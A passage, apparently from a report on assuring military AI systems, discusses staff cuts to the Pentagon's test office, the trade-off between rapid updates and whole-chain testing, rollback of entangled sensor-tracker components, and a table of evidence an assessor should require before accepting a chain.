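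Staff who assess individual programs told GAO that they had taken on more programs, or programs outside their expertise. They thought weapons with undocumented shortfalls were now more likely to reach troops. The staff had an obvious stake in the matter, but GAO also concluded that the cuts limit how deeply and broadly the office can oversee testing. The loss of expertise matters for hidden dependencies because an overstretched reviewer can still read each component's test report but may not have time to check how the components affect one another.

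DOT&E's own account is more positive. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the acting director wrote that the office had continued its mission of ensuring adequate testing. GAO also found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes. Democratic lawmakers Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross called the cuts "dangerous", according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025).

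Schmidt and Guertin (2025), the office's last two directors before the cuts, argue against them in *The Pentagon’s Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*. They write that the Pentagon is fielding new software faster than it can show that the systems work together. They worry about small mismatches, such as a drone that cannot connect through a particular network under one untested condition. They also argue that less testing can slow adoption, because commanders hesitate to rely on a system whose limits nobody has measured. Automated tools may eventually do more of the testing, but cutting human testers before the tools are ready could leave the military with neither.

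Schmidt and Guertin are defending an office they led, and Schmidt approved the 2024 manual. They do not identify a weapon that failed because of the cuts, but a few months would have been too soon to expect one. They argue from experience of flaws that independent tests found after others had missed them.

There is also a good case for rapid updates. A faster update to the Patriot might have saved the 28 soldiers killed at Dhahran in 1991. Trained models need frequent retraining as conditions change, and a slow process leaves crews using systems with known faults. Schmidt and Guertin favor small updates that developers test during development and operators try alongside proven systems, in a controlled and reversible way.

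American policy has continued to favor speed. In June 2026, President Trump directed the military to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). Guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect in September (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). A November memo is intended to reform the lengthy approval process for counter-drone weapons, which need their own sensing chains (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

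Small, reversible updates are harder to make when a chain's components are entangled. In the earlier example, the team installed a more sensitive detector and changed the tracker's rule from 3 detections in 5 frames to 4 in 6. If the new detector then caused trouble and the team restored only the old one, the chain would be running a combination that nobody had tested. The tracker would confirm 90.1 percent of real objects, compared with 94.2 percent in the original chain and 98.4 percent in the updated one. A safe rollback therefore restores the last complete version of the chain, including its hand-set thresholds and the crew's instructions.

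The time between updates matters less than whether testers finish examining one change before the next arrives. Monthly updates are too frequent if the whole-chain test and review take six weeks, but daily updates may be acceptable if they take an afternoon. Suppliers should wait for the review to finish before changing the chain again, unless they are repairing a fault that is already endangering people. Even then, the team should test the repaired chain as soon as possible and record which tests it skipped.

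### Evidence to require before accepting a chain

The assessor should ask for evidence about the exact version that crews will use.

| Evidence | Reason to withhold acceptance |
|---|---|
| A map of every output and its users, traced in the working system and checked with crews | Withholding an output on the test bench affects something that is not on the map |
| A hazard analysis written before the tests, covering current crew procedures | A safety constraint has no test |
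| Whole-chain results on recordings the developers have never seen, separated by condition | The supplier offers only averages or scores for single components |
| Tests with copied reports and disconnected links | Stated uncertainty shrinks while the real error does not |
| Counts of joint failures in difficult conditions | The supplier has multiplied separate failure rates |
| The origin of the training labels, and a sample that analysts labeled without seeing the model's output | The chain's own output is the only support for some labels |
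| Timed trials in which ordinary crews face faults without warning | The crew takes longer to understand a fault than an engagement allows |
| Fault logs and complaints, with the developers' response to each | Crews regularly clear a fault that nobody has explained |
| A rehearsed return to the last complete version | The team can restore only single components |

A program will rarely have all of this for every condition. The assessor can then accept the chain for a narrower use, such as displaying tracks without recommending an engagement, or operating only in the weather and traffic that the tests covered. When AI replaces an existing system, the Ministry of Defence allows a team to argue that the new risk is no greater than the old one. That would be a low standard if the old system were the Patriot of 2003. The ministry also recognizes that testing leaves too much uncertainty for some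 applications, and that teams must not adopt AI in those cases.

Acceptance should also lapse when the conditions it was based on change. A new data link, a second radar nearby or a different rule for the crew can create a dependency that the tests did not cover. The assessor should therefore list such changes in the approval and state which tests the team must repeat after each one.
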